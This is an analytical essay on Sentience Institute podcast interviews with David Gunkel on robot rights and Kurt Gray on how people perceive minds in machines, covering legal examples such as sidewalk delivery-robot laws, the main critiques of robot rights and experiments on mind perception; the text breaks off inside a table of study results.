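# The Sentience Institute Podcast on Robot Rights and the Psychology of Mind Perception

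## The podcast, its guests and the terms they use

The Sentience Institute Podcast is an interview series about which beings deserve moral concern and how people come to extend it to them. In late 2022 it aired two interviews about machines. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, discussed whether robots can and should have rights. Kurt Gray, a social psychologist, discussed whether and how people see minds in machines. The two topics are connected in practice. Gray has long argued that people rely on their impression of what a being can think and feel when they judge how to treat it.

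### From farmed animals to digital minds

The institute behind the podcast is a small American nonprofit think tank, which spent $154,362 in 2022 up to November (Sentience Institute, 2022). It opened in 2017 and worked at first on farmed animals, then added artificial sentience (AI systems that could feel) in late 2020. It reasoned that although nearly all sentient beings today are biological, artificial ones may be far more common in the distant future, and few if any other organizations had made their inclusion in society a priority (Sentience Institute, 2021). *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes digital minds as the institute's focus, with a survey on animal farming still running alongside.

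The podcast followed the same path, but later. Sentience Institute launched it in December 2019 with three episodes, each with a leader of an animal advocacy group: Kevin Schneider of the Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of animals; Pei Su of ACTAsia, which runs humane education in China; and Ria Rehberg of Veganuary, which runs an online vegan pledge. Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, was the first host. Over the next year or so, the guests included makers of plant-based food, a specialist in cultured meat, an organizer of mass protest and a philosopher who wants to help wild animals. Artificial minds came up in mid-2021, in two interviews with Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering. The podcast then released no episodes for a year.

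The podcast returned in August 2022 with a new host, Michael Dello-Iacovo, and an episode on AI. The guest, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wants a moratorium on developing artificial sentience. In the introduction to Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), Dello-Iacovo said that the institute had "pivoted" away from farmed animals over several years.

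The podcast's stated aim took longer to change. Introducing episode 20, Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), Dello-Iacovo still said the podcast interviewed activists, entrepreneurs and researchers about "the most effective strategies to expand humanity's moral circle." Sentience Institute (2023) kept that description for episode 21 in January. By episode 23, Sentience Institute's *Eric Schwitzgebel on user perception of the moral status of AI* (2024), the description no longer included activists, entrepreneurs or strategies. The podcast now interviewed researchers "about moral circle expansion and digital minds," and Dello-Iacovo explained digital minds as AIs that seem to have mental faculties such as autonomy, agency and sentience.

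"Seem" does a lot of work in that definition. An AI with no inner life at all counts as a digital mind if it gives the right impression, so how people perceive AI becomes part of the subject, alongside what AI is. (The old emphasis survives in podcast apps, where Sentience Institute's blurb still names Harris as host and mentions farmed animals.)

Schwitzgebel's episode, from February 2024, appears to be the most recent. It was still at the top of Sentience Institute's feed in May 2026, and a podcast directory still listed 23 episodes in mid-June. Pauketat did not mention the podcast when reviewing 2025.

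### Two interviews from just before ChatGPT

Gunkel teaches in the Department of Communication at Northern Illinois University. He started working on the moral standing of machines in 2006, when by his account he could count the people in the field on his fingers. His books on the subject include *The Machine Question* (2012) and *Robot Rights* (2018). He also builds software, and when a stranger on Twitter told him to shut up because he did not work in the field, he sent the man the code of a neural network he had made.

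Gray trained as a geophysicist and looked for natural gas before deciding that he cared more about people than rocks. At the time of the interview, he was a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he ran the Deepest Beliefs Lab, formerly called the Mind Perception and Morality Lab.

Gray's interview came out on October 31, 2022, as episode 19, and Gunkel's on December 5, as episode 20, but Dello-Iacovo interviewed Gunkel first. He told Gunkel that the Metzinger episode, dated August 10, "came out last week," so the two must have talked around the middle of August. In Sentience Institute's *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception* (2022), Dello-Iacovo said he had spoken to Gunkel "recently" and asked Gray to respond to Gunkel's case.

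This is the closest the two men come to a debate, though Gunkel never got to answer Gray. Dello-Iacovo mainly relayed the argument that mistreating machines might make people treat each other worse, along with a comparison to the legal rights of corporations and rivers. Gunkel had credited the argument about mistreatment to another scholar, Kate Darling, and had presented a different argument as his own. Gray gave a lukewarm reply that perhaps one day AI rights could be written into law, but that it seemed premature, so it is hard to tell what he would think of Gunkel's own position.

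Both episodes were recorded before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Gunkel's appeared five days after the release, so it is easy to misread as a response to the new chatbots. The examples in the two transcripts come from the months before: Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the image generator DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3, and LaMDA, the Google language model that the engineer Blake Lemoine had declared sentient that summer. Gray said he had talked a lot with chatbots and that they sometimes "seem pretty human," but this was a niche experience at the time. In *What Does Sentience Really Mean?*, Anthis (2023) noted how much more mainstream discussion followed ChatGPT's release. When Schwitzgebel came on in 2024, he could use ChatGPT and the companion app Replika as familiar examples of how a product's design affects what its users believe about it.

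None of this dates Gunkel's argument much, because he deliberately doesn't base it on what machines can do. It matters more for Gray, who was describing attitudes, which can change once people have a talking machine on their phones.

### Other minds, and how people perceive them

Gray began with an old philosophical puzzle, the problem of other minds. Each person has direct access only to their own mind. On a video call, Gray pointed out, he sees a face on a screen and can't even see the back of the other person's head, so for all he can tell, he might be talking to a robot with a fleshy mask. The same problem arises in person, where someone who hears "I love you" has to infer the feeling from the speaker's words and behavior.

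Gray calls that inference mind perception. His example is his parents' two akitas. When the dogs stare at a wall, Gray sees two animals thinking about nothing, while his parents see nostalgia for the way things were, or reflection on the state of the government. Gray was joking about the government, but the example shows how researchers can measure how much mind people attribute to a thing, and what raises or lowers that amount, without first settling how much mind is really there.

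Gray defined anthropomorphism as perceiving more mind in something than most people would guess it has. At the other extreme, dehumanization is denying people the minds they do have. The first definition depends on what most people would guess, which is a problem if most people are wrong about a new kind of thing.

Gray said people ask him all the time what a mind is, and admitted, "I never have a good answer." He tried describing it as something that takes in information, does something with it, and produces behavior, and added that there is also something it feels like to be the thing in the middle.

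He was firmer about how minds look from outside. People judge them along two broad dimensions:

- **Agency** is the perceived capacity to think, plan and act. People see a lot of it in a corporation like Google and not much in a dog.
- **Experience** is the perceived capacity to feel and sense: pain, fear, love, the taste of a strawberry. Here the dog comes out well ahead of Google.

An ordinary adult scores high on both and a rock on neither. Something can also score high on only one, so a robot may strike people as clever but not as able to suffer. Gray's experiments are largely about that combination.

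Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, good or bad. It resembles experience in Gray's sense, but it concerns what the being itself feels, not what observers perceive in it. In LSE's *Jonathan Birch interviews with Ed Winters (Earthling Ed)* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Birch makes two points that people often miss: sentience covers positive states as well as pain, and it is different from intelligence. Metzinger doubted that mice have anything like the wandering inner chatter of a human mind, but he added that a creature does not need it to be sentient.

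Dello-Iacovo used "consciousness" to mean a stream of thought, but Metzinger replied that consciousness has little to do with thinking. People who answer survey questions about "conscious" or "sentient" AI have had no such discussion, so a yes should be interpreted with some caution.

A machine's sentience can differ from the experience people perceive in it. People could feel no sympathy for a sentient machine in a plain box, but feel it for a machine with large eyes that begs for its life and feels nothing. Schwitzgebel proposes an "emotional alignment design policy", under which companies should build AI systems so that users' emotional reactions fit the systems' real moral status.

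### Agents, patients and the moral circle

Gunkel also used a dog to explain the moral terms. A moral agent is a being that others can praise or blame for what it does, and a moral patient is one that others can wrong or benefit. People don't hold a dog responsible for barking at the postman, but they do blame a postman who kicks the dog. The dog is therefore only a patient, while the postman, like any ordinary adult, is both. Gunkel complained that most work in AI ethics dealt with agency, specifically how people can use machines without bad results. He wanted to know whether the machines themselves could be patients.

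Gray used the same two terms for the categories into which observers sort people, with heroes and villains in one and victims in the other. Gunkel calls a dog a moral patient to make a claim about what people owe the dog, whereas Gray uses the term to describe how people see someone, and he thinks this habit of perception often misleads them. Evidence of what people perceive does not establish what they owe, so a finding that most people see no feeling in robots would not answer Gunkel's question.

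The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society takes into account. Dello-Iacovo described it to Gray as a circle with oneself and one's closest people at the center, which might widen to include other species and, if they turn out to be sentient, AI systems. Attitudes toward pets have shifted this way within living memory. Gray said people used to kick their dogs or leave them in a doghouse, and now they buy them sweaters and have their DNA tested. But he wondered whether widening the circle might reduce concern for other people, so that someone fussing over their dog's sweater is more likely to walk past a homeless person.

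Dello-Iacovo also brought up substratism, a term modeled on racism and speciesism. It means discounting a mind because of the material it runs on, for instance giving a feeling machine less weight than a feeling animal only because the machine is made of silicon.

### Why Gunkel says "robot"

Many of the things Gunkel and Gray discussed have no arms or legs, and Dello-Iacovo began by asking Gunkel why he talks about robot rights and not AI rights. Gunkel said that "robot rights" alliterates, that it is easy to say, and that he inherited the phrase from the legal scholars and philosophers who wrote on the subject before him.

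Gunkel called the historical reason the most important. "Artificial intelligence" comes from an academic workshop at Dartmouth College in the mid-1950s. "Robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which adapted the Czech word *robota*. Gunkel translated *robota* as worker or slave laborer, though strictly it means the forced labor itself. In the play, the robots serve human masters and then revolt, so the word has been tied to the question of how people treat robots from the start.

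Dello-Iacovo suggested that a robot has a body and an AI need not have one. Gunkel partly agreed, but said that even the cloud has a body, though it does not look like a human one. It is made of servers, wires and fiber cables, draws power and adds to carbon emissions. For the rest of the interview, "robot" was shorthand for both robots and AIs.

The shorthand does little harm to an argument about legal standing but is riskier with psychological evidence. Gray told Dello-Iacovo that how much mind people see in a robot depends partly on how the robot looks, so a result about a machine with a humanlike face may not apply to a text-only chatbot.

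### What the interviews are good evidence for

An interview is good evidence of what a guest thought and was willing to defend at the time. It can also include admissions that seldom appear in journals, such as Gray's about defining a mind. It is much weaker evidence of what studies found, because guests quote their results from memory.

In its summary of Gray's episode, Sentience Institute asks why people would rather give up "hundreds of hospital beds" than let AI make moral decisions. In the conversation, Gray put the break-even point at something like 50 beds, though some people refused at any number. He said he ought to look at the data and that the study never really made it into the published paper. He was also vague about whether an effect in another experiment had shrunk or vanished, and he described one set of studies that was still unpublished.

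Dello-Iacovo was also a sympathetic questioner. He worked for the institute, which wants the moral circle to grow, and Gunkel sat on a panel at a conference it co-organized that October. Dello-Iacovo sometimes pushed back, for example by pointing out that nobody minds when children treat stuffed toys as if they had feelings. But he mostly asked Gunkel to explain his view and left the hard objections to others.

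The institute labels its transcripts "Automated, imperfect." Most of the errors are harmless, such as the host's name appearing as "Michael Ho Yvo" in one version of episode 23. A more serious error occurs in Gunkel's transcript, where he explains Kant's *indirect* duties argument, which holds that cruelty to an animal is wrong because it corrupts the person and so harms other people. A few sentences later the transcript has "direct duties," which would mean that people owe the duty to the animal itself. Kant denied this. The context makes Gunkel's meaning clear, but anyone who quoted that sentence alone would get the argument backwards.

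The page for episode 23 lists Schwitzgebel as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, but he teaches at UC Riverside. Dello-Iacovo also introduces him as a Berkeley professor in the recording, so the error did not come from the software.

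## David Gunkel's case for robot rights and the objections to it

Gunkel's 2018 paper *The Other Question* treats whether robots can have rights and whether they should have them as separate questions. He takes the distinction from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that facts about how things are don't settle how they ought to be. In the interview with Sentience Institute, Gunkel said robots can have rights because a legislature only has to pass a law. Whether it should pass one is a harder question, and the answer depends on what kind of world people want to live in.

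The 2018 paper crosses the two questions, which gives four positions:

- **Robots cannot have rights, and should not.** Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone could grant rights to or deny them.
- **Robots can have rights, and should.** Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza hold this about some possible future AIs.
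- **Robots can have rights, but should not.** The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people could create machines with a claim to rights, and that they should choose not to.
- **Robots cannot have rights, but should.** Kate Darling, who studies how people treat robots, would have the law protect some of them for the sake of people, whatever the robots lack.

"Can" means something different here from what it meant in the interview. If a machine can have rights simply because a legislature can pass a law granting them, nobody could hold the first or fourth position. Those positions make sense only if "can" means that a machine has whatever qualifies a being for rights. Birhane and colleagues could accept Gunkel's point about legislatures and still say that legislators who granted rights to machines had misunderstood what a machine is.

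Gunkel is also more cautious about whether robots should have rights than his reputation suggests. He once posted a photograph of himself on Twitter with a sign reading "Robot Rights Now." But in *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, Gunkel (2020) asked whether even one robot can or should have rights and wrote, "I honestly can't answer that question," adding that he was sure only that people need to face it now.

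### A delivery robot at a crosswalk

Gunkel complains that both sides hear "robot rights" and think of human rights, such as the vote. To avoid this confusion, he uses the analysis of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, who separated rights into claims, privileges, powers and immunities. Gunkel's favorite example is the sidewalk delivery robot. He told Dello-Iacovo that twelve US states had recently given these robots the rights of a pedestrian.

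Virginia was the first, in 2017. Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian" in the same circumstances. In Hohfeld's terms, that works out roughly as follows:

| Kind of right | What it means to hold one | The robot in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else has a duty to the holder | A driver has to yield to it at a crosswalk, as to a person on foot |
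| Privilege | The holder has no duty to refrain from doing something | It may travel on the sidewalk, at up to 10 miles per hour |
| Immunity | Someone else has no power to change the holder's legal position | A town may not ban it from the roads where the state allows it |
| Power | The holder can change someone's legal position, for example by signing a contract | The section gives it none |

The example supports Gunkel's point well, because a robot can have a right of way without having the right to vote, and without anyone first deciding whether it has a mind. Gunkel stressed that the legislators were not ruling on whether robots are persons.

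His figure of twelve is less certain. In 2021, Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reported that ten states and Washington, D.C., explicitly allowed the robots, citing an executive at Starship, which makes them. FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* credits Axios with a count of twelve. By the end of 2022, at least 23 states had some law on delivery robots, according to Smart Cities Dive. A state can let robots operate without giving them a pedestrian's rights. By the time of the interview, twelve was probably too low for the number of states that allowed the robots, though it may have been too high for the number that gave them those rights.

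State laws also differ in how they treat the robots. Pennsylvania classes robots weighing up to 550 pounds as pedestrians. The West Virginia Code's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* gives them a pedestrian's rights but requires them to yield to actual pedestrians. The Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 437 (HB 606)* (2026) treats the *operation* of a robot like a pedestrian or a bicyclist, with some exceptions.

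It isn't obvious that any of these rights belong to the robot. Thomas Basbøll, who blogs about academic writing, argued with Gunkel about the Virginia law in the summer of 2022, in a series of posts that ended with *Robots, Rights, and Writers* (2022). Basbøll thinks the driver's duty at the crosswalk is to the robot's operator, just as a man who hits someone with a plank he is carrying is at fault, not the plank. Gunkel disagreed, and after some correspondence they agreed on how to state his view, which is that the device itself has the rights and the legal relation is between driver and robot.

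Virginia's wording supports Gunkel a little. The Code of Virginia gives a pedestrian's rights to "a person riding" a bicycle on the sidewalk, so the legislators knew how to name a human holder of rights, though a delivery robot has no rider to name. The rest of the robot section supports Basbøll. The operator must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and anyone who uses a robot to commit a crime is criminally liable. The robot has responsibilities on paper, but people are liable when it fails to meet them. Basbøll also points out that Hohfeld thought only persons could have rights and duties, which makes it awkward for Gunkel to rely on him.

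Basbøll proposes asking whether a court would ever hear a case brought on behalf of a robot rather than its owner. He predicts that a judge would dismiss it at once. It is hard to see why anyone would bring such a case when the owner could sue.

### Persons, things and corporations

Gunkel traces the difficulty to Gaius, a second-century Roman jurist who distinguished persons, who can come before a court, from things, which persons own. Western law still relies on this division, so people who want legal protection for something often have to argue that it is a person. The Roman division was less strict than Gunkel suggests, because Gaius dealt with slaves under both headings, as human beings without freedom and as property. This somewhat supports Gunkel's view that robots fall between the two categories, although slavery is a troubling precedent.

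In the interview, Gunkel said that the law might need more categories. His book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) sets out the arguments for treating machines as things and those for treating them as persons, then sketches a middle way based on the ideas of the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, according to a review, *David J. Gunkel. Person, Thing, Robot* (2024).

For now, Gunkel would rather compare a robot to a corporation than to an animal. People can guess what a dog wants, such as food or a walk, but he told Dello-Iacovo that current machines have no interests. A corporation is also an artifact, and Gunkel said it became a legal person so that others could sue it. It is also spread out, with no single location. Dello-Iacovo had asked about an AI that controls several robots, for which losing one might be like losing a limb, and corporate law already handles entities without a single body.

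But if machines have no interests, it is hard to say what their rights would be for. Gunkel's 2020 essay describes two theories of who can have a right. The will theory requires the holder to be able to claim the right. The interest theory also covers those who cannot, such as infants, but normally requires them to have interests to protect. Today's robots seem to meet neither requirement. Gunkel responds by asking why people might need robots to have rights. He mentions a French proposal to give home devices like Alexa a right to privacy that would protect the family's data. The obvious objection is that the law could give that right to the family instead.

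Some states have tried to rule out AI personhood in advance. Queen Mary University of London lists Utah's 2024 legal personhood amendments, alongside the delivery-robot laws, as legislation on the rights of machines. Utah barred its government bodies from recognizing AI, land, animals or bodies of water as legal persons. Idaho and North Dakota had already passed similar laws. Such a law prevents a state from granting AI legal personhood as it does for corporations, but it doesn't necessarily stop the state from giving a robot the right of way, since on Gunkel's account that doesn't require personhood.

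### Sentience and the spread of cruelty

Gunkel listed three arguments for robot rights in the interview. The most familiar comes from the animal movement. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason, and later defenders of animals, including Peter Singer, built on that. Blake Lemoine extended the argument to LaMDA. Gunkel pointed out that Lemoine couldn't look inside LaMDA to see whether it felt anything, so he judged it by its conversation, as in Alan Turing's test.

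Schwitzgebel and Garza have a version of the argument that doesn't mention sentience. As restated in *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights* (Schwitzgebel, 2023), it holds that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open which differences are relevant. Someone would also have to find out whether a given machine has them, and Gunkel doesn't want to wait for that.

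His second argument, which he credits to Darling, extends Kant's indirect-duty argument from animals to robots, so it doesn't depend on what the machine feels. Part of Kant's worry was that cruelty sets a bad example. Kant rejected Descartes's view that animals are mere mechanisms, although Gunkel said that Kant shared it. Kant thought people owed animals no direct duties because animals lack reason. So he was warning against cruelty to creatures that he believed had some inner life, and applying the warning to a machine that has none takes a further step.

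Whether cruelty to machines leads to cruelty to people is an empirical question. The examples in the interviews are evidence that people sympathize with robots, but they don't show that those who hurt robots then treat people worse. Gunkel cites studies in which people find it hard to harm a robot even after being told that it is just like a toaster. In the podcast interview *Robot Rights with David Gunkel*, Byford and Gunkel (2020) discussed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that crossed Canada before vandals destroyed it in the United States. People mourned it on social media.

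Gray brought up the classic experiment in which children watched an adult punch an inflatable Bobo doll and then attacked it themselves. That supports Kant's point about bad examples, but the children only copied what they had seen done to the same doll, which is very different from attacking a classmate. A proper test would assign people to treat a machine cruelly or kindly and then measure how they treat other people. Gunkel also offered some counterevidence, recalling early fears that moviegoers would lose touch with reality. "We figured it out," he said. If people can keep films separate from life, they may be able to do the same with robots.

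Gray accepted the moral half of the argument in his interview. He doesn't want his kids to be rude to Alexa, because kids shouldn't be rude. But he thought changing the law to protect AI was "a little premature." This answers Darling's argument well, since parents can teach manners without a law, but it answers Gunkel's wider case less well. Gray said he wasn't ready to give chatbots the right to vote, marry or choose where to work, and Gunkel says robot rights are different from these human rights.

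Gunkel had already rejected "wait and see" in 2020. He told Byford that law changes slowly and that a robot appearing in court to ask for its rights is science fiction. He wanted the legal categories ready before people need them. This argument is more convincing for some rights than for others. States had to decide who goes first at a crosswalk as soon as the robots arrived, but a right not to be switched off is much less urgent, particularly if Gunkel is correct that current machines have no interests.

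### The relational approach and the river

Gunkel calls his third argument his own, though he developed it with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and says it has older roots in environmental and feminist ethics. On this relational approach, a thing's moral status depends on how it stands in relation to people, not on what it is. People have responsibilities toward dirt and rivers, for example, even though dirt feels no pain and a river feels no displeasure. Gunkel takes from Levinas the idea that people respond to others first and sort them into "who" and "what" afterward.

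He also finds support outside Western philosophy, in Indigenous ideas of kinship and in Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies in which a person exists through a community. He added that some Confucian scholars speak of robot *rites*, meaning rituals shared by people and machines. But he warned against raiding other cultures for useful ideas. In *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, Puzio (2024) argues that robot ethics needs to take relations with animals and technology more seriously.

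Gunkel gives the example of his grandfather, who raised hunting dogs and shot the ones that wouldn't hunt, as he would have disposed of any broken tool. Gunkel treats his own dog as a member of the family, and his vet calls him a "pet parent." Dogs haven't changed much in that time, so he concludes that people's relationship with them has.

But dogs could suffer in his grandfather's day too. Most people would say that his grandfather's generation didn't notice this or didn't care, not that dogs gained moral status when families let them onto the sofa. If status comes from the relationship, it is hard to explain what the grandfather did wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that feels nothing but has a devoted user might count for more than a feeling machine in a warehouse that nobody meets.

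Byford raised a milder version of this worry, that two people could relate to the same thing differently and reach opposite conclusions. Gunkel agreed that this was a potential problem but also saw it as an opportunity, because people would have to challenge each other and discuss it. That may help the people, but the machine or animal has no part in the discussion. Gunkel acknowledged to Dello-Iacovo that those inside the moral circle always decide whom to admit, and that Mary Wollstonecraft had to address her case for the rights of women to men. Unlike a machine or animal, though, Wollstonecraft could make the case herself.

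Müller (2021) is harsher in *Is it time for robot rights?* He found that several proposals that try to settle the question without the usual conditions for moral status, including the relational turn, are unmotivated and have "highly problematic consequences."

The Whanganui River in New Zealand is the usual example of how the relational approach could look in law. In 2017, as part of a settlement with Māori tribes, Parliament granted legal personality to Te Awa Tupua, the river understood as a living whole. In Gunkel's reading, the tribes needed the river to have legal personhood in order to protect it, whether or not they thought it was a person. Basbøll objects that the rights belong to Te Awa Tupua, which he compares to an incorporated town, and not to the watercourse itself.

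On either reading, the river has a community that has lived with it for centuries. The settlement also provides for two people to act on the river's behalf, one chosen by the tribes and one by the Crown. A delivery robot's obvious representative is the company that owns it.

### Rights for robots or for their owners

*Robot Rights?* (Birhane and van Dijk, 2020) dismissed robot ethics debates as, at best, "First World philosophical musings." The 2024 paper, written with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, adds that the closest legal analogy to robot rights is corporate rights. Birhane and her coauthors think corporate rights have mostly weakened workers, consumers and voters, and they worry most that robot rights would likewise protect AI companies from legal accountability. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) also argues from the record of corporate personhood.

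Gunkel and his sharpest critics both compare robots to corporations. He likes the model because personhood let people sue corporations, while his critics object that it also gave them political power. Because personhood did both, there is reason to examine particular rights rather than "robot rights" in general. Virginia's right of way leaves the operator insured and liable, so it doesn't shield anyone from responsibility. A 2017 resolution of the European Parliament was riskier. It suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a robot owed damages but had no money, its manufacturer could avoid paying. More than 250 experts signed an open letter against such proposals.

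Critics also say the debate is a distraction. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that it can draw attention away from the harm AI systems already do to people, and extends this criticism to some relational approaches. In 2020, Gunkel answered this kind of complaint by saying that thinking about robots gives people a vocabulary for protecting other things that are neither human nor animal, which matters in a climate crisis. This answer is fairly weak, because the lawyers who won legal personhood for the Whanganui River did not need to think about robots to do so.

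Bryson objects for a different reason, which is that people make robots. Although nobody chose what dogs would be able to feel, engineers choose what to build and can avoid building anything to which people would owe something. According to Gunkel, she has called robot rights a ridiculous notion and a waste of time. He told Byford that he wouldn't call Bryson's side wrong, but that it holds on to a "residual humanism," which puts people at the center and treats everything else as a resource. He blames that attitude for much of the damage to the environment. He may be right, but someone could want to protect the environment and still agree with Bryson about what to build.

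Gunkel made a better reply in passing, while talking about his dog. He said that designers can intend a machine to be a tool, but "users will always subvert designers." Even if Bryson is right about what engineers should build, people may still treat the result as a companion, and children were already saying thank you to Alexa.

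## Kurt Gray's experiments on how people see minds in machines

Gray's distinction between agency and experience goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), which he wrote with Heather Gray and Daniel Wegner. They ran an online survey about thirteen characters. Several were people at different stages of life, from fetus to adult. The others included a man in a vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, and Kismet, a robot with a movable face. Respondents compared two characters at a time on one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or exercising self-control.

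The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They called one group of eleven capacities, including hunger, fear and pain, experience. They called the other seven, including self-control, memory and planning, agency. Experience accounted for 88 percent of the variation between characters and agency for only 8 percent. God scored high on agency and very low on experience. People saw some agency in Kismet, though less than in an adult, and almost no experience.

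Later researchers have questioned whether there are two dimensions. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues note that studies have typically found one, two or three. The disagreement is partly about method. Comparing characters as different as God and a frog shows how people tell them apart, but it may not show how people think capacities fit together within one being. In *Rethinking People's Conceptions of Mental Life* (2017), Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman studied the latter by asking people which of 40 capacities a being such as a robot or a beetle had. They found three groups of capacities, which they called body, heart and mind. Hunger and pain fell into a different group from pride and embarrassment, although Gray's experience dimension includes all four. In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really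 Are There?* (2019), Bertram Malle also found three, but he separated moral and mental self-regulation from simpler ways of dealing with the world, such as perceiving and communicating.

Malle's distinction matters most for machines. A route planner takes in information and acts on it, but few people would say it can resist temptation or tell right from wrong. Gray's "agency" covers both kinds of ability, so a middling score for a robot could mean people think it is good at one and very bad at the other.

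### Doers and sufferers

Gray and Wegner call the habit of sorting people into moral agents and patients moral typecasting. It mainly makes it hard for people to see a doer as a sufferer. In the Sentience Institute interview, Gray gave the example of an action film, where nobody worries much when Arnold Schwarzenegger gets stabbed, but a light slap to the victim seems monstrous. People also expect Gandhi to bear pain well, so muscles don't explain the effect. In Gray's studies, people thought that someone committed to good or evil could hold a hand in ice water for longer. He accepted that real heroes may be somewhat tougher than average, but thought people stretch the stereotype too far and neglect the suffering of people such as doctors.

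People seem likely to see machines as doers. Machines are built to take over work from people or animals, so Gray, Yam and colleagues call them "agents of replacement" in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter Gray was working on at the time of the interview. If typecasting applies to machines as it does to people, people will find it hard to see a capable robot as a victim, whatever it feels.

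### The experience gap

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and suddenly seem creepy. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. One explanation is that something about the faces is wrong. Gray's explanation is that a humanlike face makes people sense that the robot can feel, which they think machines shouldn't be able to do.

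He and Wegner tested this in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012). In one experiment, people watched a video showing either a robot's humanlike face from the front or its wiring from behind. Those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving and thought it more capable of feeling. In the second experiment, people read about a computer instead of seeing a face. They were more unnerved by a computer that could feel than by an ordinary one, but a computer that could plan and act for itself did not have this effect. The third experiment described a man, and people found him most unnerving when he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear.

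The second experiment is the most convincing because people reacted to a written description, so a strange face can't explain their response. The third is harder to interpret. Gray compared a man without feelings to the killer in *American Psycho*, and people may find such a man unnerving because he sounds dangerous rather than because he violates their idea of a human being.

Gray prefers the name "experience gap" because he doubts that better engineering can close it. He said it would be "real creepy" if Dello-Iacovo opened his head to show a circuit board, however human he had looked before. But Gray also predicted that people would get used to robots that feel, as the main character of the film *Her* does when he falls in love with his phone's operating system. If he is right, the gap depends on people's expectations, which can change.

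He then described unpublished work led by his graduate student Danica Wilbanks, which suggested that people fear a robot with feelings would resent being made to vacuum floors and eventually rise up. Gray and Wilbanks do not appear to have published it since. Some of the Sentience Institute's own experiments suggest that this fear is more complicated.

### Whether people still see agency without experience

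Pauketat and her coauthors wrote about an imaginary assistant called Corion, which does calculations and summarizes information. Some participants read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and others that it could do neither. Some read that it felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze, and others that it felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. The first two experiments, with about 250 Americans each, varied only one of these traits. The third and fourth, with 741 and 1,451 participants, varied both.

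In all three experiments that varied autonomy, it raised people's sense that AI in general might be harmful. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, when participants read nothing about autonomy. These results don't refute Wilbanks's finding, since the questions did not mention resentment. But they suggest that people worry more about an AI acting on its own than about it having feelings, both of which a robot uprising would require.

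People who read about an autonomous Corion were more inclined to say that AIs deserve respect. If typecasting carried over simply to AI, making Corion more of a doer should have reduced concern for AIs as possible victims. When Corion was already sentient, adding autonomy made no clear difference. The test is imperfect because the moral questions were about AIs in general and Corion was only one example, but the results give no sign that people assume an independent machine can't suffer.

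One reason may be that people tend to infer each trait from the other. In the first experiment, telling people only that Corion was autonomous raised their ratings of its sentience by about 30 points out of 100. In the second, telling them only that it was sentient raised their ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. These effects were much weaker in the later experiments, where participants had information about both traits, so people can imagine agency without experience when it is explicitly described to them.

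Corion is fictional, however, and people rate real products differently. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak et al., 2025), 975 people rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. The AIs scored low on experience, which fits Gray's account, and people thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But the AIs also scored low on agency, somewhere between inanimate objects and ants. People still held some of them morally responsible for harm, and gave a self-driving Tesla about as much responsibility as a chimpanzee.

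"Agency without experience" therefore fairly describes the difference between the two scores, but it overstates how much agency people see in machines. "A little agency and almost no experience" is more accurate. The Corion experiments also give some reason to expect both scores to rise as AI products act more independently, unless their makers tell users plainly that the products feel nothing.

### Who should decide about surgery and parole

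Gray's most developed work on the consequences of these perceptions is about moral decisions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of online workers in the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants read about a life-changing decision made by either a human or a computer. They rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make the decision, and usually how well the decision-maker could think and feel.

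The table shows the average ratings for the first six studies and one replication. For the studies that measured perceived mind, it also shows whether the machine's apparent lack of agency or of experience accounted for more of the gap between human and machine.

| Decision | Human | Machine | Text said the machine had no compassion | What explained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | No | Not measured |
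| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | No | Agency |
| Risky surgery; the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | Yes | Experience |
| Drone strike; four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | Yes | Experience |
| The same strike, repeated | 2.77 | 1.65 | No | About equal |
| Drone strike; good or bad outcome | 3.53 | 1.90 | Yes | Experience |
| Risky surgery; the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | No | Agency |

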